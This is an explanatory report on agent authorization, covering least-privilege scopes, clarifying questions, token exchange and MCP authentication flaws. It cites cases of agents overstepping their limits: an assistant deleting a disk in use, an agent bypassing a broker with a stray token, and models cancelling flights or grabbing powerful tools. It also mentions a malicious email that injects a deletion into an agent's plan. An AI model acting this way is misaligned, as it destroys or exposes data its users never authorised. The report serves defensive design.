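In one example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on a single read-only computer. The payment goes through at the right price and the provider delivers, but the result includes an administrator's credential. A check on the purchase would find nothing wrong, but step 5 would reveal the credential and step 6 would reject it.

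The final step is to check resources together, because a set of them can be dangerous even when each one is acceptable. A policy might let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. It might also allow only one helper program, and a spending limit would not stop an agent from signing up for four free ones under different names. A refund doesn't undo an acquisition either, since the agent may still have a working credential.

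In the main tests, Zhu and Wang's design accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. When they connected it to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both safe cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. These results show that the rules work as intended on cases the designers wrote themselves, without real cloud accounts or purchases. The design works only if every acquisition passes through the broker and the broker can prevent the result from being used until it has been checked. An agent that found a stray token, as one did at PocketOS, could bypass the broker.

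The firm can apply the main idea without building the whole system. The assistant can create new computers switched off and with no default identity, and a separate program can check their settings before turning them on. For copied data, the program can check who has access to the new table before the assistant fills it. The program should also label each new resource with the task it belongs to, so that the assistant can delete its own temporary files later. The label should lapse if anything else starts to use the resource, since other work may come to depend on a temporary copy, as may have happened with the disk `halden-old`.

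### When to ask the person

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, used a shopping game to study the decision to ask a question. An assistant had to work out which item a customer meant, and could ask up to three questions about details such as brand or price. A right answer added 1 point, a wrong one deducted 1 and each question deducted 0.1. If two items are equally likely, guessing scores 0 points on average, while asking one question that identifies the item and then answering scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

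A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, did badly without training. It asked a question in 51.9% of the clear cases, often whether the customer wanted to add an item to the cart, and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained a separate component to choose between asking and answering. In over 99% of its decisions, this component asked if more than one candidate remained and answered otherwise. That rule suits a game where all mistakes carry the same penalty and the customer always answers correctly. In an office, opening the wrong file wastes a few seconds, but deleting it may lose a year of orders.

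*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that takes the harm from mistakes into account. It considers the possible answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time. If one question would identify the right record, the assistant should ask when *p* × *h* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that it has the wrong record, *h* is the harm from acting on the wrong one and *c* is the burden of asking.

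If answering a question takes Ines half a minute and fixing a wrong edit takes two minutes, the assistant should ask only when its chance of being wrong is above 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%. If a wrong deletion causes 2,000 minutes of extra work, it should ask whenever the chance is above 0.5 ÷ 2,000, or one in 4,000. A firm is unlikely to know its assistant's error rate that precisely, so the assistant should always ask before such actions.

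The comparison also shows when a clarifying question is useless. If the two best candidates for "the launch document" are identical copies, Northwind receives the same thing either way, but a gate with a fixed margin would still trigger a question.

In a test on planning household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, where simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often correctly chose to answer first. But real users have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. Ines may not see that the assistant changed the Leeds address until a delivery goes missing, and by then a 30-day undo period may have ended.

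Current evidence is against leaving this judgement to the model. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should refuse or ask about. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. When the models should have held back, they did so in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report, so the risk of changing something did not make them more careful. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

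Newer models may do better, but more reasoning is not an obvious cure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. The firm should therefore put the rule in the gate, where it applies whatever the model decides. It could start from the four levels of risk that Suresh Babu and Indukuri used:

| Action | Possible harm from the wrong record | Rule for the gate |
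|---|---|---|
| Read or search | opens the wrong file | act, and name the file in the answer |
| Draft or prepare | wastes work on the wrong account | act, and show the account in the draft |
| Send, share or update | discloses or corrupts data | ask unless one candidate is clearly ahead |
| Delete, cancel or close | may lose something for good | always ask, and show what will disappear |

The type of action is only a rough guide to whether it can be undone. In the firm's document store, a deleted file stays in the bin for 30 days, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. The inventory's "undo" column should therefore override the table where the two disagree. The gate also has to check the whole plan before its first irreversible step, because it is too late to ask about rebooking after the flight has been cancelled.

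Ines may not be the right person to ask, either. If the assistant had asked her whether to delete the disk `halden-old`, she might well have said yes, because the name fits "old copies" and an account manager has no reason to know what the database reads from. The assistant should have asked the engineer who runs the cloud host and included the time the disk was last used.

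## Comparing permissions from different systems

Ines has confirmed that she means Northwind Traders in Dublin, so the assistant knows which record to use. It also needs permission to use that record, and several different permissions may be enough for the job. Under the principle of least privilege, the firm should choose the smallest of these, so that the assistant gets no more authority than the task needs. Someone therefore has to work out which of two permissions is smaller.

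Few organisations come close to least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts on several cloud hosts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found excess access in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Haste probably explains some of this excess, but sometimes a narrower permission is hard to identify or doesn't exist.

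### What permission names hide

Services disagree about which operations belong to the "read-only", "write" and "admin" permission levels, and so do people. For *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) had a language model label tools as "read", "write" or "administer", and asked an independent person to label 150 of them. The labels matched for 82% of those 150 tools. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the model's label was "write" and the person's was "administer".

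Names can also mislead about how two permissions compare. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *MiniScope* that Google Calendar's scope for reading only public events allows more methods (operations a program can call) than its scope for reading events in general, though it applies to fewer events. They also found that Outlook's `Mail.Read` isn't part of `Mail.ReadWrite`, although the names suggest it is.

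Even a permission labeled "read-only" needs checking, because it may allow changes. Google's `cloud-platform.read-only` scope allows 61 methods that change something, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026). Xu inferred this from the type of web request each method uses, after excluding requests that look like changes but only read, so a few of the 61 may not change anything.

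### Footprints and the subset order

It is safer to ignore the names and compare what the permissions allow. Xu does this with sets:

- *M*(*s*) is the set of operations that scope *s* allows.
- A grant *F* can contain several scopes. Its footprint, *A*(*F*), is everything that at least one of them allows.
- *F* is sufficient for a task *T* if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*), meaning that the footprint includes every operation in the task.
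- *F* is smaller than *G* if *A*(*F*) ⊂ *A*(*G*), meaning that *G* allows everything *F* does and something more.

A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller. There can be more than one. Suppose the assistant only has to look up a delivery address, and the customer database has these three permissions:

| Permission | Read address | Change address | Read contracts | Delete customer |
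|---|---|---|---|---|
| `contact.edit` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `customer.view` | yes | no | yes | no |
| `customer.admin` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All three permissions are sufficient. `customer.admin` is larger than either of the others, so least privilege rules it out. Of the other two, only `contact.edit` allows a change, and only `customer.view` reveals contracts. Neither footprint contains the other, so the two grants are incomparable and both are minimal, and least privilege gives no basis for choosing between them. The database's maker could solve this by adding a permission that only reads addresses, but the firm has to use the permissions that exist.

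### The BigQuery example

Xu gives a real case from BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large tables. An agent that needs to read a project's metadata, which is information about the project rather than the data in it, can use either of two scopes:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
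| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

Both scopes are minimal. `bigquery` covers fewer methods and services than the other scope but allows more than twice as many kinds of change. A firm might therefore prefer `bigquery` if it is worried about a leak, or the other scope if it is mainly worried about an accidental deletion.

The counts are only a rough guide to either risk because they weight all methods equally. One method that deletes a whole table can do more harm than fifty that edit labels.

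### Measurements from Microsoft and Google

To find out how common such cases are, Xu used Microsoft's and Google's published tables of which permissions allow which operations. Google's table covers 23,852 methods in 517 interfaces, and 46% of them accept more than one scope. Microsoft's table covers Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as Outlook, Teams and the staff directory. The table's 22,305 entries link endpoints, the addresses that programs call, to 919 permissions.

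Neither company publishes a list of what agents do, so Xu generated tasks from the tables. A typical Google task consisted of every method for one kind of resource, and a Graph task consisted of a group of endpoints with similar addresses. A program then listed every minimal grant for each task.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | No single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for a signed-in employee | 493 | 29.8% |
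| Graph, application acting by itself | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, acting for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random groups of 2, 3 or 5 methods | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer-grained scopes. When there is a choice of minimal grants, the alternatives can differ greatly in how much they allow. For example, to edit a message in a Teams channel, an agent can hold a minimal grant that reaches 6 endpoints or one that reaches 265. In the two main Graph modes and the Google resource tasks, the widest minimal grant allowed more than ten times as many operations as the narrowest in 17–28% of the distinct sets of alternatives.

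Microsoft also gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. These levels are little help with incomparable grants, because both grants have the same level in 67% of such pairs in one main mode and 74% in the other. For example, Microsoft gives level 4 to both `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. An application that has to list and create permission grants can use either one.

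This may not be a mistake, because both permissions let an application create new permission grants, which could open up much more than 11 endpoints. The smaller number is therefore misleading. Microsoft also gave the same level to both grants in 61% of the pairs where one clearly contained the other. The main problem is therefore that four levels are too few to rank 919 permissions, whether or not the grants are comparable.

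Designers of a finer scale would still have to choose what to measure. Xu compared each pair of incomparable grants on four measures: operations, changes, services reached and whether the grant included administrative functions. Two of the measures put the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the Google pairs, and for 15.7% and 23.4% of the pairs in the two main Graph modes.

The build-up of permissions from step-by-step requests was a small problem, at least for Google. In 23,448 generated workflows, an agent that chose the narrowest option at each step ended with a minimal grant for the whole job at least 98.8% of the time.

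These rates describe the published tables. A firm whose agents mostly read calendars might never encounter an incomparable pair, while one whose agents manage staff accounts might encounter them every day. The tables also omit conditions on individual resources, such as a rule that Ines can open only her own customers' records. Xu argues that such conditions could only make more permissions incomparable, but a condition could also make one of two minimal grants insufficient for a task, leaving a single smallest grant. The rate for real tasks could therefore be higher or lower than the published tables suggest.

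### How language models choose

Xu also gave six leading models 285 Graph tasks, each with a mixed list of minimal and larger grants, and told them to choose the grant that added the least authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but chose the one that allowed the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one, so different views about which risk matters most can't fully explain those choices.

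In a separate test, the models chose only among minimal grants. They picked the narrowest 54.6% of the time when given only the names, and 79.9% when also given the number of operations each grant allowed. A firm can therefore improve an agent's choices by showing it these counts. But the test supplied a list of grants, whereas a real agent has to write its own request and may request too little access or name a scope that doesn't exist.

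Models did much worse in *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which asked ten models to choose from 20 skills, which are written instructions for a type of task. The paper ranked the skills on five levels, from observing to bulk administration. The models failed 35.5–52.7% of the time, mostly by choosing a skill at a higher level than the request needed. The FORTIS prompt did not ask for the least authority, which probably explains part of the difference from Xu's 99%.

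*FORTIS* avoids the BigQuery problem by design, since each request has exactly one lowest-level skill that can do it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) likewise discards cases where it is unclear which tool has more privilege. This is sensible for a test that needs a right answer, but even a perfect score doesn't show which of two incomparable grants a model would choose.

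The test by Yang and colleagues instead shows how agents react when a tool fails. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three that are more powerful. All six can do the job, but the ordinary tools fail at first with a temporary error. Six of eleven models used a powerful tool too early in over 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so without trying an ordinary tool in 5 scenarios, after trying one in 13, and after trying two in 35.

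Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test with eight models and added each tool's privilege to its description. For Qwen3.5-397B, early use of powerful tools fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model often tried all the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one, so the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. That share rose to 51.1% with an added instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools.

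Training may not be enough either. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained to use less privilege did no better than the original on these scenarios under the default prompt, at 45.0% against 45.2%. It did better when the prompt also included an instruction to show restraint. Withholding a permission limits the agent more firmly than any of these measures, so the rest of this section covers how to decide which permissions to withhold.

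### Computing a minimal set of scopes

MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, stands between an agent and the services it uses. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in it. In symbols, it minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

where *x*ᵥ is 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. A scope's cost is the number of methods it allows. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes that the agent doesn't already have.

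The solver always gives an answer because it compares totals instead of sets. In the BigQuery example, it would choose `bigquery`, at a cost of 286 against 565. But a firm can change the costs. Suppose it counts each method that changes something as *w* methods that only read:

- `bigquery` costs 142 + 144*w*.
- `cloud-platform.read-only` costs 504 + 61*w*.

The two are equal when *w* is about 4.4. If the firm thinks a change is four times as serious as a read, the solver picks `bigquery`, but at five times it picks the other scope. Few managers could say which number is right, and a user who sees only the solver's answer won't know that the answer depends on that number.

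A solver is most useful for finding unneeded access. Zhu and colleagues compared the access that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested in 2025 with the access their advertised functions required, and found six connectors that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The 50 included methods for changing and deleting email, although the interface described the connector as read-only.

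MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time. Its confirmation prompts are a larger burden on the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, 18–60% needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The solver also takes the agent's plan as given. If a malicious email causes the agent to add a deletion, MiniScope works out the smallest grant that includes deleting, and the user has to notice the problem.

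### Consent to effects instead of tools

Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege has to cover the choice of tool, the values in a call, and how much data the tool returns. But Mellafe Zuvic (2026) writes in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that many agent frameworks treat giving an agent a tool as permission to use it.

The usual consent prompt has the same weakness. Suppose the assistant asks to search the sales folder for a price, and Ines clicks "Always allow". The host records only that the search tool is allowed, so the assistant can later search everyone's home folders without asking. Approving the `execute_sql` tool to read data would also let the assistant delete data.

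*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that asks users to approve effects instead. It classifies each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. A call goes through without a prompt if all four fall within something the user has already approved. Otherwise, ConLeash offers choices such as "this file" or "this folder". This is the subset order again, except that the program asks the user when no earlier approval contains the new call.

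ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of steps in 984 test traces. In 50 real work sessions by six developers, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved, while a standing approval for the whole tool caught none. The researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted, so the result shows that the program applies its definition well but is weaker evidence that it asks for approval when users would want it to.

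In a study of 16 people, 13 said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but each ConLeash permission was limited to a particular folder, recipient or similar boundary. These narrower permissions seem better for people who are tired of prompts.

The main drawback is delay. A language model takes 4.69 seconds to classify each call, and checking the rules then takes 8.2 milliseconds. The real sessions averaged about 29 calls, so classification would add over two minutes to each session, although storing earlier classifications could remove most of that delay.

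The classification can also introduce its own errors of meaning. ConLeash treats the public internet as broader than the internal network, so under its basic ordering, permission to send data to the internet also covers internal addresses. A firm that wants its assistant to read public websites but never contact its payroll server would need a separate rule. ConLeash also failed to enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", because it couldn't tell internal email domains from external ones.

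### Authorizing the task itself

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing an agent's permissions on the user's task instead of on scopes. A scope can let an agent make transfers, but it can't limit the agent to one transfer of $100 to Bob. Finer scopes don't solve this, because the right amount may depend on something the agent has yet to look up.

In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account:

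1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. Chase uses a language model to translate the text into code, and ordinary software works out from the code which transfer to expect: to Citi, for the balance divided by four.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 with a signature, so the agent can't alter the number unnoticed.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 to Citi. This matches, so Chase makes the transfer. For $101, or for another recipient, Chase would ask the user first.

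Sharma and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. The system stopped all 634 calls to ask the user. With the original wording, it also needed to ask the user in 29 of the 100 tasks. After the researchers rewrote the unclear tasks, it completed all 100 without asking.

The translation costs 0.2 to 3.8 US cents per task, depending on the model, and each server incurs this cost separately. Each server also has to run a language model or sit behind a trusted program that runs one. Each server also receives the user's whole request, which the Model Context Protocol is designed to keep from servers.

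For a request such as "Change the Dublin address to 3 Mill Lane", the benefit would be large, because the assistant could change only one field of one record. "Clear out the old copies" is much harder. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the task is clear. But each server interprets the text independently, so the document store and the cloud host might both interpret "the old copies" as referring to their own files. Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt could contain a request for more than the user intended.

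The design also authorises what the user asked for, whether or not the firm allows it. If Ines had explicitly asked the assistant to delete the disk `halden-old`, the cloud host would have found a matching task. Sharma and colleagues expect a separate set of access rules to handle this, so the firm would still need its policy.

### A procedure for choosing a grant

An administrator once had to give people broad roles because nobody could set up new permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this no longer applies to agents, because their tasks arrive as text from which a program can work out permissions. Even without such a program, the firm can do the following once for each common type of task:

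1. **List the operations.** Include the calls that a server makes behind the scenes, since one tool may use several methods. Leave out anything the task could do without.
2. **Find the alternatives.** For each operation, look up every permission that allows it. Google and Microsoft publish this. For other services, the inventory or a test account has to supply it.
3. **Build the possible grants.** Combine permissions so that every operation is covered, and drop any permission that a combination doesn't need.
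4. **Compare footprints.** List everything each grant allows, and reject any grant whose footprint contains another's. If a tool checks Ines's permissions as well as the assistant's, work out how the two combine first.
5. **Describe what is left.** Count the operations, changes, services and administrative functions, then look for individual operations that matter more than the counts suggest, such as creating new permission grants.
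6. **Show the alternatives to whoever answers for the data.** For Northwind's address, this is the administrator of the customer database, not Ines.

Xu recommends the last step in particular. A useful prompt for the BigQuery case might read: "Both options let the assistant read the project's details. The first also lets it change data in BigQuery. The second gives it access to 27 Google services, mostly to read data." An administrator can choose between these in a few seconds, but "Allow `bigquery`?" doesn't show how the options differ.

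Sometimes every option is too broad, as the PocketOS token was. The firm then has to filter requests before they reach the service, or use row policies. The inventory should record the chosen grant, the rejected alternatives, the reason and the date, because a provider can later add operations to a permission the firm has already approved.

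## Passing a user's authority through servers and other agents

The administrator of the customer database has given the assistant `contact.edit`, which is enough to change Northwind's address. But the assistant's call goes through an MCP server, which signs in to the database with its own account, and that account can edit every customer. If the database checks only the server's account, the administrator's choice of `contact.edit` has no effect.

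### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. To let the compiler collect statistics, Tymshare gave it the right to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had that right, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

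The compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody later gave the program a new right. Blocking the whole directory would not have been a good fix, because some people had legitimate access to it.

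Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and nobody who lacked a capability for the billing file could pass one on.

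The firm's MCP server is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose Tomas, who works in logistics and doesn't look after Northwind, asks the assistant to change Northwind's address. The server receives the customer number N-204 and the new address, then signs in to the database with its own account. The database therefore allows the change, although it would have refused Tomas.

### Three ways to sign in to the last service

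The server can sign in as itself, as the user, or with a credential that names both. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call the second option impersonation and the third delegation. Here is what the database receives in each case when Ines makes the request:

| | Server as itself | Server as Ines | Both identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal in the credential | the server's account | Ines | Ines, with the server as the party acting for her |
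| Permissions the database can check | the server's | Ines's, within the token's scope | Ines's, the server's or both |
| Entry in the database's log | "server changed N-204" | "Ines changed N-204" | "server changed N-204 for Ines" |
| Missing from the log | who asked | that a program made the change | possibly the assistant, if the credential names only the server |

The firm's policy lets the assistant change only the records of customers "assigned to the person asking", and forbids it to delete anything in production. To apply the first rule, a service needs the identity of the person asking. To apply the second, it needs an indication that the assistant is involved, since Ines may have the right to delete things herself. The first design doesn't identify Ines to the last service, and the second doesn't identify the assistant, so only the third can give that service what it needs to apply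 the whole policy.

Impersonation also makes investigations harder. If 400 address changes at three in the morning are logged under Ines's name, nobody can tell from the log alone whether she or a program made them.

Many services accept only an ordinary account, so the first design is sometimes unavoidable. The MCP server then has to check Ines's rights itself before it uses its own account, and record her identifier in its own log. The account should also have as few permissions as possible, to limit the damage if the server's check is wrong.

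### Token exchange

Jones and colleagues' standard describes how a server can trade the token it received for one that the next service will accept. For Northwind's address, the exchange could go like this:

1. The assistant calls the MCP server with a token that identifies Ines and is valid only for that server.
2. The server sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token", along with an "actor token" that identifies the server itself. It names the customer database as the target and asks for `contact.edit`.
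3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this server may act for Ines. The subject token can contain a field, `may_act`, that names a party allowed to do so.
4. The authorization server issues a new token for the database. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

The main fields of the new token might be:

```json
{"aud": "customer-database",
 "sub": "ividal2",
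 "scope": "contact.edit",
 "act": {"sub": "customer-mcp-server",
         "act": {"sub": "firm-assistant"}}}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies an earlier actor. The actor token is optional, but a developer who leaves it out can get only impersonation, and the resulting token no longer identifies the assistant or the server. The request still succeeds, so the developer may not notice.

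Under the standard, a service must base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors nested in the token are "informational only", so the database may log `firm-assistant` but must not use that name to enforce a rule about the assistant. Instead, the firm can have the authorization server apply the rule when it issues the token, or run a separate copy of the MCP server, with its own identity, just for the assistant.

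Cancelling the first token doesn't necessarily cancel the second, because the standard creates no lasting link between them. If Ines loses her access during a task, a token issued a moment earlier may keep working until it expires. Short token lifetimes limit this problem.

### Standards work in late 2026

Token exchange leaves many decisions to each service, and several groups are trying to fill these gaps. Most of this work happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Its working documents, called Internet-Drafts, are proposals that may change or expire.

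Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that services have no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors over several token exchanges. They define six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a service discloses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to record who acts for whom across different kinds of token. The IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including one for carrying an identity from one organisation to another and one for keeping evidence of a user's consent.

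A broader draft has made more formal progress. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, propose best practices based on existing standards instead of a new protocol. By September 2026, an IETF working group on the identity of running programs had adopted the draft and replaced their text with its own version.

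*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, covers the same problems. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes fields for the person or agent who delegated a task, the purpose, any limits and the whole chain of delegation. Only the first field is mandatory, and it identifies whoever delegated most recently. If the assistant passed Ines's request to a second agent, that field would identify the assistant, and Ines would appear only if somebody had filled in the optional chain. NIST's standards initiative for agents also covers identity.

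Two services can therefore both support token exchange and still treat the same delegation chain differently. A firm connecting tools should record in its inventory whether each service reads `act`, whether it logs it, and whether it uses it to decide access.

### Caller identity confusion

A server can exchange the right token only if it can identify the caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies servers that don't tie an authorization to the caller it was meant for, a flaw it calls caller identity confusion. Such a server may ask for authorization once, store the result and use it for every later call, whoever makes it. Tomas's request could then run with the authorization that Ines gave an hour earlier. Nobody has to steal a credential, and the service behind the server receives a valid one.

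Huang and colleagues built a checker that combines static and dynamic analysis. The static part reads a server's code without running it. It finds the point where a tool call starts to have an effect, follows the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as writing a file or contacting another service, and looks for an authorization check on the way. But code alone often doesn't show whether a stored authorization belongs to the current caller. In those cases, the dynamic part runs the server in a controlled setting, calls the tool and records whether the call succeeds without a fresh authorization.

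They collected 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript from public collections, and the checker classed 2,846 of them (46.4%) as vulnerable. The paper's breakdown adds up as follows:

| Class | Servers | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No authorization | 1,279 | runs the tool without any check |
| Cached authorization | 242 | checks once and reuses the stored result |
| Inconsistent authorization | 1,639 | checks while running, but relies on shared memory or covers only some calls |

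These classes overlap, since they total 3,160 and there are only 2,846 vulnerable servers. A server with several tools can probably fall into more than one class. The breakdown also lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those, the vulnerable share would be 53%.

Popular servers were not safer. Among servers with more than 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, 65% were vulnerable, compared with 52% of those with 50 or fewer, although the popular group had only 66 classified servers.

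The checker missed 7.7% of authorization checks in Python code and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false-positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. A missed check makes a safe tool look unsafe, while a false positive makes an unsafe one look safe, so the errors may somewhat inflate the number of tools counted as unsafe, but they are too small to remove the problem.

A larger uncertainty is how people use these servers. A program that runs on Ines's laptop and accepts calls only from her assistant may not need to check the caller. Huang and colleagues assume that someone else can reach the server over a network. The 46.4% is therefore the share of published programs whose code would not distinguish between callers, and the share of servers in use that put data at risk could be much lower.

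Their remedy is to create a separate session for each connection and tie the token and the caller's identity to it. But if the server identifies callers by `client_id`, every request from the firm's assistant has the same one, so Ines and Tomas would still share a session. The assistant needs a separate session for each employee.

### Authentication in remote MCP servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked at servers that were running on the internet. They found 7,973 and recorded how each one checked its callers:

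| Method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the sampled open servers were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database exposed by mistake, and anyone could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

Part of the unevenness may come from the history of the Model Context Protocol. Its first version, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate callers. The protocol made OAuth the required framework for web-based authorization in March 2025, and in June it began requiring servers to check whether a token is meant for them.

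Authentication alone doesn't establish whose authority a request carries. If a whole firm shares one fixed key, the server can verify that a request came from the firm but not which employee it is for. OAuth can identify the employee if the server keeps each person's authorization separate.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The 119 aren't a random sample, because they include only servers on which a new client program can register itself automatically. The researchers had to exclude 316 servers because of strict corporate access controls, and those may well have been better protected.

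Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the 119 servers. Such registration is convenient because a server's operator can't know every host program in advance. But a `client_id` obtained this way shows only that some program registered, so a rule that relies on "the assistant's `client_id`" needs other evidence that the program is the firm's assistant. Eighty-one of the servers also acted as clients of another service, so each had to keep two authorizations, one on each side, matched to the same person.

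### Why authority should shrink along a chain

The assistant may also pass work to another agent, which may call a server, which calls a service. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats the whole sequence as a "composite principal". If the participants are numbered from 0 (Ines) to *n* (the last agent), and *K*ᵢ is the set of things that participant *i* may do, then the chain as a whole may do

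*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

An action is allowed only if it is in every set. Adding another agent can shrink the set of allowed actions but never enlarge it. A powerful agent at the end of the chain therefore can't do more for Ines than she could do herself, and a hijacked agent gains nothing from the rights of the agents after it.

The answer depends on what the sets contain. Suppose Ines asks the assistant to correct a date in the Northwind launch plan and move the file to the archive. The assistant gives the job to a document agent. Each participant's permissions come from a different system:

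| Participant | Permission names | Operations allowed on the launch plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | `edit`, `manage` | change text, move, rename |
| Assistant | `write`, `manage` | change text, move, rename, delete |
| Document agent | `write`, `manage` | change text, move, rename, delete, share outside the firm |

`manage` is the only name that all three have in common. An engineer who intersects names would send `manage` to the document store, where it covers moving, renaming, deleting and sharing. The document agent could then delete the plan or share it outside the firm on Ines's behalf, though she isn't allowed to do either. It also couldn't correct the date, which she is allowed to do, because that permission has a different name.

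If the engineer intersects the operations instead, the ones left are changing text, moving and renaming. These cover both parts of the request and exclude deleting and sharing. The engineer has to compare the permissions first, because this method needs a list of the operations each permission allows.

Operations must also stay attached to their resources. Suppose every participant may read all customer files but delete only drafts. A program that intersected the participants' operations and resources separately would keep both "delete" and "customer files", and might conclude that deleting a customer file was allowed. Tallam avoids this by defining each capability as a resource, an operation, any further limits and an expiry time.

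Token exchange can reintroduce the error. When a server requests one token for several services, every requested scope applies at every service under Jones and colleagues' standard. If the server requests `read` and `delete` for both the document store and the customer database, it is requesting permission to delete in both. The server should request a separate token for each service.

OAuth doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks, either. As Tallam notes, a client can request and receive a scope that an earlier participant never had. The authorization server has to be set up to refuse such requests. If it isn't, the database can't make up for the mistake, because it must ignore earlier actors.

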